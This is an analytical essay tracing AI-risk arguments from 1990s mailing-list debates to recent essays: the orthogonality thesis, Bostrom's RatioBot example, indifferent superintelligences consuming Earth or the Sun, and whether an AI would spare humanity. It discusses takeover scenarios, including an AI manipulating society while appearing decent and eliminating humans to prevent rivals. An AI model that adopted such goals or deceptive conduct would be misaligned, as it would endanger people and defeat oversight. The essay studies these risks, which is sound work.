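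Others still defend a position closer to Leitl's original one. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* disputes Yudkowsky's account of evolution and questions whether an AI's goals would stay stable or its makers could control it. If the goals would not stay stable, a singleton with good goals offers only temporary safety. Yudkowsky's answer in 2000 was that "an SI can see and prevent" whatever people can see coming. That covers a superintelligence that is already in control and wants its goals to last, but not the period before one exists, when competing companies decide which AIs to copy.

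## Intelligence and goals as separate things

Several posters inferred a machine's goals from its intelligence. Molloy expected fully mature intelligence to be compassionate, and Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to find the true morality and act on it. De Garis thought a vastly superior mind might see people as pests. If intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals, none of these inferences works. A very intelligent machine could be kind, cruel or uninterested in people, depending on how it got its goals.

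In a December 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky, Bostrom distinguished recognising the good from being motivated by it. In February and March 1999, he worked out what he meant by a motive in an Extropians thread that began as "FAQ Additions" and became "Posthuman mind control".

### Selecting values

On 8 December 1998, Bostrom answered John Clark, who thought that hardwiring certain actions into an AI would only make it more likely to go insane, and that nobody can outsmart a vastly more intelligent mind. Bostrom wrote, "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." He proposed selecting the machine's values wisely, so that it would not want to hurt anyone, instead of coercing it.

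Clark's objection is much stronger against rules than against values, though the designers still have to get the values right. If a machine's goal is to take the valley, it has a reason to look for gaps in a rule against doing so. If its goal is for the villagers to keep their land, it has no such reason, and greater intelligence makes it better at protecting them.

The later thread was about a FAQ that proposed building respect for human well-being into posthumans as part of "an inviolable moral code". On 23 February Billy Brown objected that this was mind control, no different from programming one's children or one another. He also thought it would fail, because nobody could hold a whole society of superintelligent, self-modifying beings to such a code for ever.

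Bostrom replied that parents shape their children's values and have a duty to do so. He argued that altering an adult's mind without consent violates that person's rights, but a designer choosing values for a mind that doesn't exist yet only decides which of several possible persons will exist. He assumed that designers would choose values the new being would be happy to have. That condition doesn't rule out much, since the contented robot workers in Moravec's retirement plan would meet it.

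Bostrom answered the practical objection by arguing that a being by definition doesn't want to change its fundamental values. He was willing to let the machine think about morality and even rewrite its own values, because he expected it to leave them unchanged. In a passage that Brown quoted on 24 February, Bostrom described the designer as selecting "one type of value (human-friendly) rather than another (indifferent or hostile)". He thus treated indifference and hostility as separate possibilities, and he did not think intelligence would automatically produce either.

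### RatioBot

On 2 March Yudkowsky asked which parts of a mind these "fundamental values" were. He said that no part of a mind both stays the same and has priority in choosing goals.

Bostrom answered the next day with RatioBot, an imaginary robot that moves around a finite two-dimensional world on a computer screen. One component of RatioBot is a long list of possible states of the world, each with a number for its value. The other simulates every sequence of actions the robot could take over the next ten moves and compares the results with the list. RatioBot then carries out the sequence that leads to the highest value.

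A world of four squares in a two-by-two grid is enough to show how this works. Suppose a wall separates the two squares on the left, so a robot starting at the top left can reach the bottom left only by going through the other two. The robot waters a villager's garden if it stops at the bottom right and poisons his well if it stops at the bottom left.

| Where the robot stops | Moves from start | Value on list A | Value on list B |
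|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right (waters the garden) | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Bottom left (poisons the well) | 3 | 1 | 10 |

On each move the robot can try to go up, down, left or right, or stay put. If it plans three moves ahead, it simulates 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sequences. It runs the same 125 simulations with list A as with list B and predicts their results equally well, including what will happen to the villager's water, but it goes to the garden with list A and to the well with list B.

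If the robot can plan only one move ahead, it compares the 2 on its current square with the 0 on the next one and stays where it is, whichever list it has. Planning further ahead makes it better at reaching the best square on its list but never turns list B into list A, so with list B the extra skill makes the robot dangerous.

Bostrom also described a slightly smarter robot, RatioBotII, with a third component that looks further ahead and sets subgoals. In the four-square world, this component could send a one-move robot with list B to the top right first, even though that square is worth nothing on the list. If someone removed the wall, the robot could go straight down to the well and would drop the subgoal. Bostrom called such subgoals intermediary and the values on the list fundamental. New information can change the intermediary goals without changing the list.

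The example also helps explain why he expected fundamental values to last. If the robot with list B could exchange it for list A before moving, it would keep list B. With list A it would go to the garden, which is worth only 1 on list B.

### Yudkowsky's mind without goals

Bostrom designed RatioBot to keep its values separate from its planning. Yudkowsky had argued on 25 February that a superintelligence would probably not have a separate set of goals. He set aside the question of objective morality and said he could write an AI that worked without initial goals. Its choices would follow from its knowledge and rules of thumb, so they would change as it became more intelligent, perhaps only "in the third decimal place". He considered goal systems a peculiarity of human minds that a superintelligence could discard.

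The day before, Yudkowsky had sketched how an AI with no goals could acquire one. The AI would reason, as he had in 1998, that the possibility of nothing having value cancels out, so it would act as if some valuable goal G existed. If it had a rule of thumb that thinking about a goal helps to achieve it, it would then have a reason to think about G. He called goals that an AI reaches in this way "Interim" and goals that programmers impose at the start "Arbitrary". He expected the two kinds to conflict.

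Bostrom replied that an AI with no knowledge of objective values would have no reason to look for them, since the search itself might be terrible. For example, if the search is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its expected value is zero, the same as doing nothing. He held that rational agents pursue their present preferences, and that someone who would rather play the video game *Duke Nukem* than search for objective values is not irrational.

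Yudkowsky's blank slate has the same gap as his 1998 argument about justified goals, because somebody has to build in the tendency to pursue what has value.

On 27 February Bostrom replied more generally that intelligent behaviour means clever action for a purpose, so anything that behaves intelligently has goals by definition. He agreed that it need not have emotions. A cold but shrewd military commander can do his job without feelings about it, but he has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

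The definition establishes less than Bostrom needed. An agent may have a purpose whenever it acts, but its purposes may change from year to year. They may also be spread throughout its knowledge and habits rather than held in a list that a designer could write or inspect.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagreed less about what to do in practice. Bostrom had pointed out that if an objective morality exists and superintelligences will find it, giving them respect for human rights at the start can do no harm, because they will replace it if it is wrong. Yudkowsky said he could be happy with that outcome, but he would still rather explain the reasons for a goal to the AI than impose the goal. He worried that a conflict between the imposed version and the AI's own version might drive the AI insane.

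### Whether people change their fundamental values

On 28 February Bostrom wrote that people don't deliberately change their fundamental values, only lesser ones, and that they judge those changes by their more fundamental values. He made an exception for a "mind-scan" case from an earlier message, probably a scenario in which others can read an agent's values and treat the agent accordingly.

Yudkowsky answered that people switch fundamental values whenever they change religion. His own had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and finally to "do what is right".

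Bostrom replied that fundamental values can change without a rational choice, as they may at puberty. He added that people misdescribe what drives them, and that a professed ideal is often more of an "official policy", since few people would suffer torment and death for theirs. He also argued that someone who discovers a conflict between two supposedly fundamental values may settle on a weighted sum of them, in which case neither was fundamental by itself. He thought "do what is right" sounded almost like "do what is the best thing to do", which is empty.

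Yudkowsky said it was not empty for him, because he would stop working towards the Singularity if he came to think it was wrong. On 3 March he added that RatioBot was a poor model of a human being. In his view, people have innate desires, which stay the same, and purposes, which can override those desires. A purpose is a belief about what one ought to do, so a person can rationally give it up when its justification fails.

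He asked whether Bostrom would change his mind or refuse to listen if a Power appeared and reported that all Powers shared Bostrom's values exactly, except that theirs did not include bliss. Bostrom agreed that the human mind doesn't work like RatioBot, but said he didn't understand what it would mean for a value to be true. He said that if he met such a Power, he might conclude that he had misdescribed what he wanted.

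This defence makes Bostrom's claim hard to test, because any value that somebody gives up can be said never to have been fundamental. Yudkowsky had seen that if a convert's old religion was never truly fundamental, then "make people happy" might not be truly fundamental in a machine either, even if its programmers thought it was. Programmers can check RatioBot's values by reading the list, but today's developers have no such list, because a neural network's goals, if it has any, are not written down in one place.

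Brown thought the answer depended on how the designers built the mind. He expected flexible, rational minds to be the hardest to influence for long, because bright and open-minded people tend to change their views unpredictably. He also expected posthumans to realise that their morality had been written by humans, ask why killing is wrong, and find no provable answer.

However, a machine could still care without having such an answer. Bostrom had compared respect for human rights to most people's concern for their children's welfare, and parents don't stop loving a child because they can't prove that they should. He ended by calling it an open question whether AI values would hold, but he felt that with enough care "we can probably avoid" mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate humanity.

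### What moral principles leave undecided

Even if a machine's values never change, its makers may not know how it will act on them. On 25 February, Brown gave the example of an AI that starts from "harming humans is wrong". It might extend the rule to all sentient life, then to all living things, and conclude that killing a cow is as bad as killing a person. If it also believes that it may use force to prevent murder, it might blow up a McDonald's to save the cows. Brown didn't consider this case likely, but he argued that nobody has a reliable method for predicting what conclusions a mind will draw from a set of moral principles.

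Bostrom thought this problem would "paradoxically" become easier with a superintelligence, because its makers could state its values in ordinary language. They could avoid unintended results by giving it an explicit desire to interpret all its values as they had intended. They would have to supply only that desire, because the machine would be intelligent enough to work out what they meant.

Brown replied the next day that he had been thinking of human-level and moderately superhuman machines. He wrote that even people who share a philosophy argue bitterly about its consequences, and that a smarter mind would see implications its makers had missed. Bostrom agreed that this could be a greater problem with human-level AIs and suggested confining them or having a group of people watch them closely.

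His proposal helps most when the makers had a clear intention and expressed it badly. If they never thought about cows, or disagreed about them, they had no single intention for the machine to recover. The machine's desire to follow their intentions is a value like any other, and its intelligence will not correct that desire if they install it wrongly.

Brown took some comfort in believing that posthumans would not suddenly become psychotic. He thought that if they adopted a morality people disliked, it would be because human values naturally led to it, and he asked whether that was all anyone had a right to expect. Bostrom said it depended on how the change came about. His answer was "emphatically NO" if selection produced AIs with selfish values, "indifferent to human welfare", and they annihilated humanity and took its resources.

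### The orthogonality thesis

Thirteen years later, Bostrom gave the idea its present name, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence is one axis of a graph and goals are the other, nearly every point stands for a possible agent.

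Readers of the 1999 posts would recognise most of this. RatioBot's list corresponds to the goal axis, and the number of moves it can plan ahead is a simple measure of intelligence. The paper adds a definition, some exceptions and a defence against rival views in philosophy.

Bostrom defined intelligence as roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This let him avoid a dispute about whether some goals are irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom took no position, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and anyone predicting what a machine will do needs to know how well it plans.

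The exceptions are modest. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom argued that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivating belief, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. Its mind might even be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires. That last possibility is a partial concession to Yudkowsky's 1999 objection that Bostrom's AIs weren't alien enough.

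Bostrom also revised his claim that agents don't deliberately change their fundamental values. He still thought an agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals, but he now listed several exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others could see it had become trustworthy, or to satisfy their preferences about its goals. It might have a final goal of becoming more compassionate. Or it might save memory by deleting a part of its goals that would almost never matter, as RatioBot could delete the line for a square it will never reach.

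Bostrom's tone had also changed. In February 1999 he wrote that if a superintelligence respected human rights as a fundamental value, people would have "nothing to fear". In 2012 he thought it might be possible to build a machine that valued human welfare, but that it would probably be easier to build one whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi.

### Objections to the thesis

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Müller and Cannon argued that the case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will surpass humans concerns general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the word changes meaning between premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

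One possible answer is that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine that is better than any person at engineering, strategy and persuasion could design its successors and take the valley, even if it was hopeless at judging whether its goal was worth having. If it did reflect on its goal, it would need a standard to judge it by. Bostrom was asking Brown for such a standard when he wrote, "Improve according to what standard?" Müller and Cannon themselves accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

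Another objection is that if morality is objective and moral judgments motivate, as internalists claim, a superintelligence would discover the moral facts and have to care about them. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replied that this misunderstands what internalism implies. The motivation that comes with a moral judgment may be too weak to determine what a machine does. For example, a machine could be slightly reluctant to flood a valley but want the reservoir much more. The machine might also predict everything people say about right and wrong without making any moral judgments of its own.

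A stronger version comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that reason requires moral conduct. According to *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of the philosopher's paper, if Kant was right and Hume was wrong, people will be less able to constrain a superintelligent machine's values, but more rational machines will have better values. Under Bostrom's definition, the thesis is consistent even with Kant's view, because a machine could be superb at planning without being rational in Kant's sense. To refute the thesis, a Kantian would have to show that nothing can become that good at planning without also acquiring the moral part of reason.

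Petersen (2016) tried to make that connection in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He argued that a machine with complex goals would have to learn them, which means reasoning about what its own goals are. He added that it would also see that no sharp line divides one agent's goals from another's, so its reasoning might become ethical by itself. This argument is somewhat plausible for a machine that is still working out what its makers intended, as in Bostrom's 1999 proposal, but much less so for a machine with a simple goal that it already understands.

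*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that intelligence and goals are not separate. It says that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and that mathematical models treat knowledge and values as independent for convenience. This may well describe evolved minds, and it fits Yudkowsky's remark that anger changes our opinion of a person as well as making us want to hit him. But even if every intelligence comes with values, those values need not include concern for humans, as a tiger's do not.

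Other critics accept that clever machines with terrible goals are possible and ask how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses proponents of defending only the possibility and then writing as if they had shown a serious probability. The charge is fair against anyone who infers catastrophe from orthogonality alone. RatioBot could have either list of goals, and the example doesn't show which one a company will install. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more careful claim that training a very capable AI does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Turning that claim into a forecast requires evidence about how developers actually produce goals.

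*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points to language models' consistently high degree of moral understanding. In one of its examples, a model was asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research and cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused for the right moral reasons. Bostrom had predicted this kind of understanding in December 1998. The answer is better evidence of moral understanding than of motives, because a machine that cared nothing for people could say the same thing. The paper also notes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly help its cause by announcing the plan.

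## Indifference: destruction as a side effect

In 1999 Bostrom distinguished between indifference and hostility as attitudes a designer might build into a machine. The danger of an indifferent machine is less obvious, since it has no intent to harm anyone. Dan Clemmensen, a subscriber to the Extropians list, had given an explanation in late summer 1996, within two months of the start of the public archive, in a thread called "Thinking about the future".

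### The thread of 1996

On 26 August Max More worried about a period when powerful AIs would run in the computer networks people depend on. He thought people could be at risk if the machines had "no regard for our interests", and he wanted researchers to pay attention to the values they built in.

Hanson replied the same day that More gave too much weight to values and too little to institutions. He argued that people live in peace largely because armies deter nations, laws deter criminals, and people need one another. The United States is not usually at war with Mexico, for example, but this has little to do with how much each American values Mexican lives, and affection is not why tall people have spared short people. Hanson saw little to fear from AIs that owned property and belonged to the same institutions as everyone else, except that they might do people's jobs better for less money.

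One reply to the fear of indifference is that most people are indifferent to most strangers, and the strangers survive. But deterrence and mutual need help keep those strangers safe. Deterrence works only on someone who can be hurt, and mutual need protects people only while each side still needs the other.

Bostrom asked whether Hanson meant that the police would come and get a malicious AI. Hanson replied on 30 August that he did, and that in the worst case "we would hunt it down and kill it", perhaps along with all its kin.

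On 3 September Bostrom asked the list to suppose that an AI was actively malicious. He thought researchers could switch off a moderately clever one in a laboratory, but a machine a million times faster than a human brain might manipulate a whole society through subtle suggestions while appearing perfectly decent. It would exploit regularities in human behaviour that people would take for coincidence. It might only have to push humanity into a disaster that was already close, such as the release of a deadly virus from a medical experiment or an escalating quarrel between China and the United States. Bostrom thought that a single such malicious machine could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

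Hanson accepted that if there were one mean super-AI and the rest of the world were far behind, "we would be at its mercy". He thought the same was true of anyone with a vastly superior technology, such as homemade black holes. But he expected the AIs to be close enough in ability to police each other.

Clemmensen thought decades was far too long. He expected an intelligence explosion so fast that a malicious AI would need only weeks. He added that malice was unnecessary, because an AI was "likely to destroy humanity as a side effect" unless one of its goals was to actively preserve humanity.

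Clemmensen had described two machines, one with the goal of destroying humanity and one with no goal concerning humanity. They call for different precautions. If malice were the only danger, engineers who could search a machine's mind and found no wish to harm people could safely switch it on. But if Clemmensen was right that indifference is also dangerous, they would have learned almost nothing about whether the machine was safe, because they needed to find a wish to keep people alive.

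Hostile machines remained part of the discussion. On 4 September Bostrom answered Hanson's point about policing. He argued that an AI with access to a nanotechnology laboratory might win before anyone else knew a contest had begun. If progress was slower, the other AIs would in effect be the first one's offspring, and they might inherit its values and reach a tacit consensus about "getting rid of the human pest". He listed three ways the first AI could turn out bad: an accident of programming, bad makers, or the discovery that annihilating humans really is for the best. In the last case, he added in brackets, "we should perhaps let it happen?" Two years later he argued against Yudkowsky that people should not engineer their own martyrdom.

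Posters on the Extropians list discussed both hostile and indifferent machines in the same week of 1996, which does not fit the account that worry about indifferent machines replaced worry about hostile ones.

### Clemmensen's Sun

Clemmensen had made the point four days earlier, on 30 August. Somebody in the thread had asked what AIs would want to destroy people *for*, and suggested "aesthetic messiness". Clemmensen replied that a superintelligence might not want to destroy humanity, but that humanity might be unworthy of its consideration and perish as "a trivial side effect" of something else. For example, the superintelligence might gather all the mass in the solar system, most of it from the Sun, and turn it into computing hardware, which he noted was "likely to be unhealthy for the humans". It might then compress the hardware into a neutron star to make it faster.

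The neutron star comes from Clemmensen's essay *Paths to the Singularity*, dated 20 April 1996. He had lost it by January 2002, when Damien Broderick posted a saved copy to SL4. In the essay, Clemmensen estimated that a computer with the mass of the Sun would run a million to a billion times faster as neutron matter than as atoms. He acknowledged that whatever emerged from the Singularity could end all human life, but thought "we should not concern ourselves with these outcomes", because it would act only after due consideration and was in any case inevitable. He argued that delaying a bad Singularity was futile, and that delaying a good one would deny its benefits to everyone who died in the meantime. He considered trying to design a good one equally futile.

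By 3 September he was hoping for a superintelligence whose morality included preserving humanity, and trying to work out how transhumanists could achieve this. This fits his side-effect argument better than the April essay does, because however carefully a machine deliberates, it doesn't help people if their survival carries no weight.

### Forste's two defences

Forste (1996) was the most persistent objector, in *Thinking about the future*. He was sure that a superintelligence could destroy civilisation if that was its main project, but he doubted that it would keep such a project for long. He argued that most of the other goals it might have would be easier to achieve with human cooperation, so they would weaken the destructive one, much as the desire for money, sex and influence usually restrains a violent person. He said he might be refusing to see the danger and asked for solid counterarguments.

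Forste had hoped for a mind that pursued many different projects at once, so that the others would restrain any destructive one. His reasoning is good against hostility but hardly applies to indifference, because an indifferent machine does damage through its ordinary projects and has no destructive one to restrain. Clemmensen replied with the case of a superintelligence that decides a maximal increase in computing capacity would serve its goals best, and he could think of many goals for which that would be true. A mind with many projects would also need more resources, and people would be safe only if one of the projects included them.

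Forste also argued that humans would be useful to a superintelligence. He recommended the later works of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that knowledge of local conditions is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner can collect it, though people can make use of it through prices. Forste wrote that a superintelligence can only compute. To act in the world, it could build a vast network of sensors and machines, or it could employ the five billion people already alive, whom he described as "sophisticated supercomputers" with senses and hands attached. He offered this as a reason for an AI to be "cooperative rather than indifferent".

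Clemmensen thought humans would be useful to a superintelligence for only weeks. He wrote that if he were the deciding part of the first one, he would increase his own intelligence, take control of a large sum of money and solve the remaining problems of nanotechnology. He would then send purchase orders to machine tool manufacturers, hire people, and build the first assemblers, machines that can copy themselves. After that, the superintelligence would no longer need employees, whose contracts and management are a cost. He admitted that he could not justify preserving humanity by its usefulness, and hoped the machine would discover "a compelling reason to be nice to humanity".

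Forste was probably right about the early stages, and Clemmensen had little basis beyond confidence for his timetable of a few weeks. But Hayek's argument is that planners should leave decisions to whoever has the local knowledge, which doesn't imply that people will always be the ones who have it. Once machines can inspect the soil and the stock in every shop, they can do the buying and selling too.

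### "For lack of anything better to do"

Four years later a subscriber who posted as Zero Powers raised the question again, in the thread "Why would AI want to be friendly?" He couldn't see why anyone expected an AI to "give a hoot about our puny, little problems", a remark that another subscriber quoted on 5 September 2000. He was not afraid that it would be malignant, like the Blight in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. But he thought that if he were the AI, he would feel that people were exploiting him when he could be exploring the universe.

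Yudkowsky answered that Zero Powers would feel this way because he was an evolved human. Evolution had given people biased goals and a sharp eye for cheats because these helped their ancestors. A designed mind has no such history, so people can't predict its behaviour by asking what they would want in its position. Yudkowsky concluded, optimistically, that if all supergoals are ultimately arbitrary, which he called the default scenario, the superintelligence should do what people ask it to, "for lack of anything better to do".

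He accused several others of the same projection that day. Michael Lorrey expected an AI to see that it owed its existence to people, learn how markets work, and trade its help for more autonomy. Yudkowsky replied that Lorrey had not explained where the desire for independence would come from. He also ridiculed the idea of having a superintelligence "put down" like a wounded pet, which was close to what Hanson had proposed in 1996. When Zero Powers objected that a mind content to grant wishes would have no curiosity, Yudkowsky said it could seek knowledge in order to grant them better, without needing to feel pleasure at the sight of a new solar system.

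On 7 September Yudkowsky answered Jon Reeves, who usually read the list without posting. Reeves thought the better question was why an AI would want to be *un*friendly. He could see no motive for exterminating or enslaving several billion people, which would take a lot of time and energy even for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky agreed that there was no motive, but said the possibility under discussion was that the machine would see "no particular difference between humans and other pieces of matter" and would use people "for spare parts". Reeves had also expected the AI to value diversity, as he thought most intelligent beings did. Yudkowsky called this anthropomorphising and asked how that goal would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code".

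In Tuesday's post, then, a machine with arbitrary goals did as people asked, while in Thursday's an arbitrary program took them apart. Both can be true only if the machines are programmed differently. A mind with no goals would not obey requests by default, because it would have no reason to, so the machine in Tuesday's post must already have some disposition to act on what people ask.

Yudkowsky had nearly said this on the 6th. He wrote that programmers give the AI "initial suggestions", which it should keep until it has something better, even if it notices that nothing ultimately justifies them. On the 7th he wrote that the AI would have a goal of being friendly because the programmers had put it there. Putting it there is the hardest step, and the casual phrase of the 5th had skipped it. If the programmers leave the goal out or get it wrong, nothing in his argument prevents the machine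 from using people for parts.

Yudkowsky also allowed that the programmers might do everything right and it would make no difference. He wrote that if there is an objective morality, the initial suggestions "will get junked anyway". On 9 September, Zero Powers asked whether he was conceding that there would be little assurance of a friendly AI. He was, because the outcome would depend on what the objective morality required, and he had accepted in 1998 that it might require everyone's death.

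The objection that people project human traits onto machines applies to hopes as well as fears. If a machine cannot be assumed to feel boredom or resentment, it cannot be assumed to have gratitude, fair dealing or a love of diversity either. Indifference requires no human trait, so the objection does not rule it out. But indifference alone does not make a machine dangerous, since a stone is indifferent to people too. To kill people as a side effect, a machine must also have a goal that takes a great deal of matter or energy. Assuming such a goal could be projection as well, because people may imagine a machine that always wants more because they do. Yudkowsky did not address this in the September posts, but he did in 2024.

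### The sentence about atoms

The idea of people as raw material appeared in the posts for years before its best-known wording did. Yudkowsky wrote of "spare atoms" in 1998. In March 1999 Billy Brown doubted that a Power would care about anything "as prosaic as its supply of atoms", because he expected it to move on from nanotechnology to something more exotic before people noticed. Bostrom asked, "Why not?" In the autumn of 2000 Leitl wrote that an AI would have "good use for all the atoms in your body". Atkins quoted him on 2 October and replied that if this was true, everyone should work to ensure that nobody ever built one.

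In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed "uncaring" separately from "hostile" among the ways an AI might behave. Five years later, he wrote the famous sentence in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." (Yudkowsky, 2006). That draft is dated 31 August. A version of the chapter was circulating on SL4 and other lists by 5 June, when Hibbard replied to it, but it is unclear whether that version contained the sentence. The sentence first appeared in print when Oxford University Press published the chapter as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). People often quote it with "made of atoms" rather than "made out of atoms."

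The scenario around the sentence resembles Clemmensen's from ten years earlier. Clemmensen's machine sends purchase orders to toolmakers, and Yudkowsky's works out how proteins fold, pays for courier delivery, and has nanotechnology within about a week. It can then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goals. Yudkowsky called this fatal unless the AI chooses the new arrangement specifically for its effect on existing things such as living creatures and people. Clemmensen had stated the same condition in 1996 as the active preservation of humanity.

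### What the argument needs

None of these posts sets out the whole argument in order. It has four premises:

1. An AI becomes so powerful that neither people nor other AIs can stop it.
2. Its final goals give no weight to whether people survive.
3. It can serve those goals better with matter, energy or space that people need in order to live.
4. It gains more by taking these things than it loses, counting the effort of taking them and any use it still has for people.

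Hanson disputed that the AI would have a lead over its rivals, and Forste disputed that it would have no use for people. To support the claim that the AI would want more resources, Clemmensen observed that more intelligence helps with almost any goal, but he gave no separate argument that the AI would be indifferent. Bostrom's RatioBot shows only that an indifferent machine is possible.

The last premise is the weakest. An indifferent machine might still leave people alone if taking their resources were not worth the trouble. Let G be what the AI gains from the resources people live on, C the effort and risk of taking them, U the use it has for living people, and K the value it places on their survival for its own sake, which is zero for an indifferent machine. The AI takes the resources if G is greater than C + U + K. The size of the universe matters only if it lowers G by giving the AI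 better uses for its time.

### What it would cost to spare people

Reeves's objection was about C. He thought of extermination as a separate job that would take its own effort. But in the valley, drowning the villagers takes the dam builders no extra work, while saving them would.

This reply has a limit that Yudkowsky did not mention. Flooding one valley kills only the people in it, so for everyone to die as a side effect, the machine must take something that everyone needs.

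Human bodies are a poor source of atoms, despite the wording of the famous sentence. Eight billion people weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, and the asteroid belt weighs some six billion times as much. During an exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan, a reader named Brian similarly commented on Econlib (2016) that harvesting dark matter would yield more atoms and energy than harvesting people.

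Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the successor to the Singularity Institute), answered objections of this kind in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He argued that the AI can take both the asteroids and the Earth, so it doesn't have to choose. An indifferent machine would have reason to harvest the living world for energy if doing so yielded more energy than it used. He recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as collecting sunlight on a square metre for a day.

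That makes the whole biosphere worth about ten days of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine that had enclosed the Sun would collect that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second, because the Earth intercepts very little of the Sun's output. So G is tiny at that stage, and a small amount of trouble might outweigh it. G is much larger at the start, when the machine has only the Earth to work with.

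Building the factories on Earth would also heat the planet. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun. An industry that used 6,000 times as much power as today's would double the heat that the planet has to shed, and the surface would warm by about fifty degrees Celsius. If power use doubled every month from today's level, it would reach that point in just over a year. Moving the factories into space first would avoid this but cause a delay, which an indifferent machine has no reason to accept for people's sake.

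Everyone needs the Sun, which was Clemmensen's original example. Soares pointed out that if the AI surrounds it with solar collectors, the Earth freezes whether or not the AI has a use for the matter on it. By 2024 the usual reply was that the solar system is so big that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. This reply was popular among "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go as fast as possible.

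That September, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculated how much energy an AI would give up by leaving a gap in its solar collectors for Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about one part in 2.2 billion of the sky, so the AI would lose that share of its energy. He compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault can easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to send it.

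Yudkowsky compared a plan for people to buy the sunlight to a plan to get the $77 by selling Arnault a single Oreo, which he can buy more cheaply elsewhere. People would be in the same position as the villager who could not outbid the computing firm for his acre. Soares gave a more brutal version, in which the AI takes people apart once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He noted that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that many of the remaining horses are there because some people like them.

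Yudkowsky acknowledged that this argument assumes an AI that wants all of the Sun's energy rather than a few gigawatts, an assumption his posts of 2000 had not examined. He argued that a company whose AI was content with one solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build another AI. An easygoing AI might also build a less easygoing one to do its work, since that could take the least effort. And if training gives an AI a hundred different wants, it will want all the energy it can get even if only one of them can always be satisfied a little better with more energy.

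The commercial reason is the least convincing of these. Companies will build machines that work hard, but a machine can work hard on a limited task and then stop. The point about a hundred wants is stronger, because a single unlimited want among them is enough to use up the Sun. It is also a reply to Forste, who had expected a mind with many projects to be safer than a mind with one.

Arnault is an awkward example, because rich people do give money away. Yudkowsky explained that he was not denying this. Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted to, but whether he would spend it depends almost entirely on what he wants and very little on his having $170 billion. A commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, accepted that superintelligences which don't care about people would not spare them the sunlight, which leaves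 open whether they would care.

An AI would not have to care much about humanity to spare it. If it valued humanity's survival at even a billionth of everything else it could do with the Sun, that would be about twice the value of the sunlight it would lose by leaving a gap in its collectors for Earth. This is the best objection to the argument, because it is compatible with nearly all of it and requires only a trace of concern. An AI that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing might plausibly have that concern, more plausibly than the programs written from scratch that the posters of 1996 had in mind.

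Soares replied that getting an AI to care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on itself, is almost as hard as getting it to care properly. It would also have to prefer actual people to whatever "puppets" it could make from the same material. A machine with a faint liking for something like humans might satisfy it with a few specimens or compliant simulations. So even the billionth has to be concern for the right thing, which is no easier to specify when the concern is small. Soares mostly asserted this difficulty and referred readers elsewhere for the reasons.

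The opposite case, in which people stay in charge, shows how much depends on caring. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun*, a LessWrong post of January 2025, was baffled by how casually people there discussed dismantling the Sun. The commenter thought humanity probably wouldn't do it, because a great many people will want to go on living on the Earth in their physical bodies. By leaving the Sun intact, they would give up far more of its energy than the one part in 2.2 billion that the machine would have to give up to leave the Earth its sunlight.

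Soares gave one more reason, which doesn't depend on the value of sunlight or atoms. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival to the first. He thought the AI would probably find it easier to take people apart than to protect everything it owns from whatever they built next. Leitl had expected AIs to kill everyone for a similar reason, as a precaution. This risk counts against leaving people alive in the comparison above, even if the AI has no use for anything they own.

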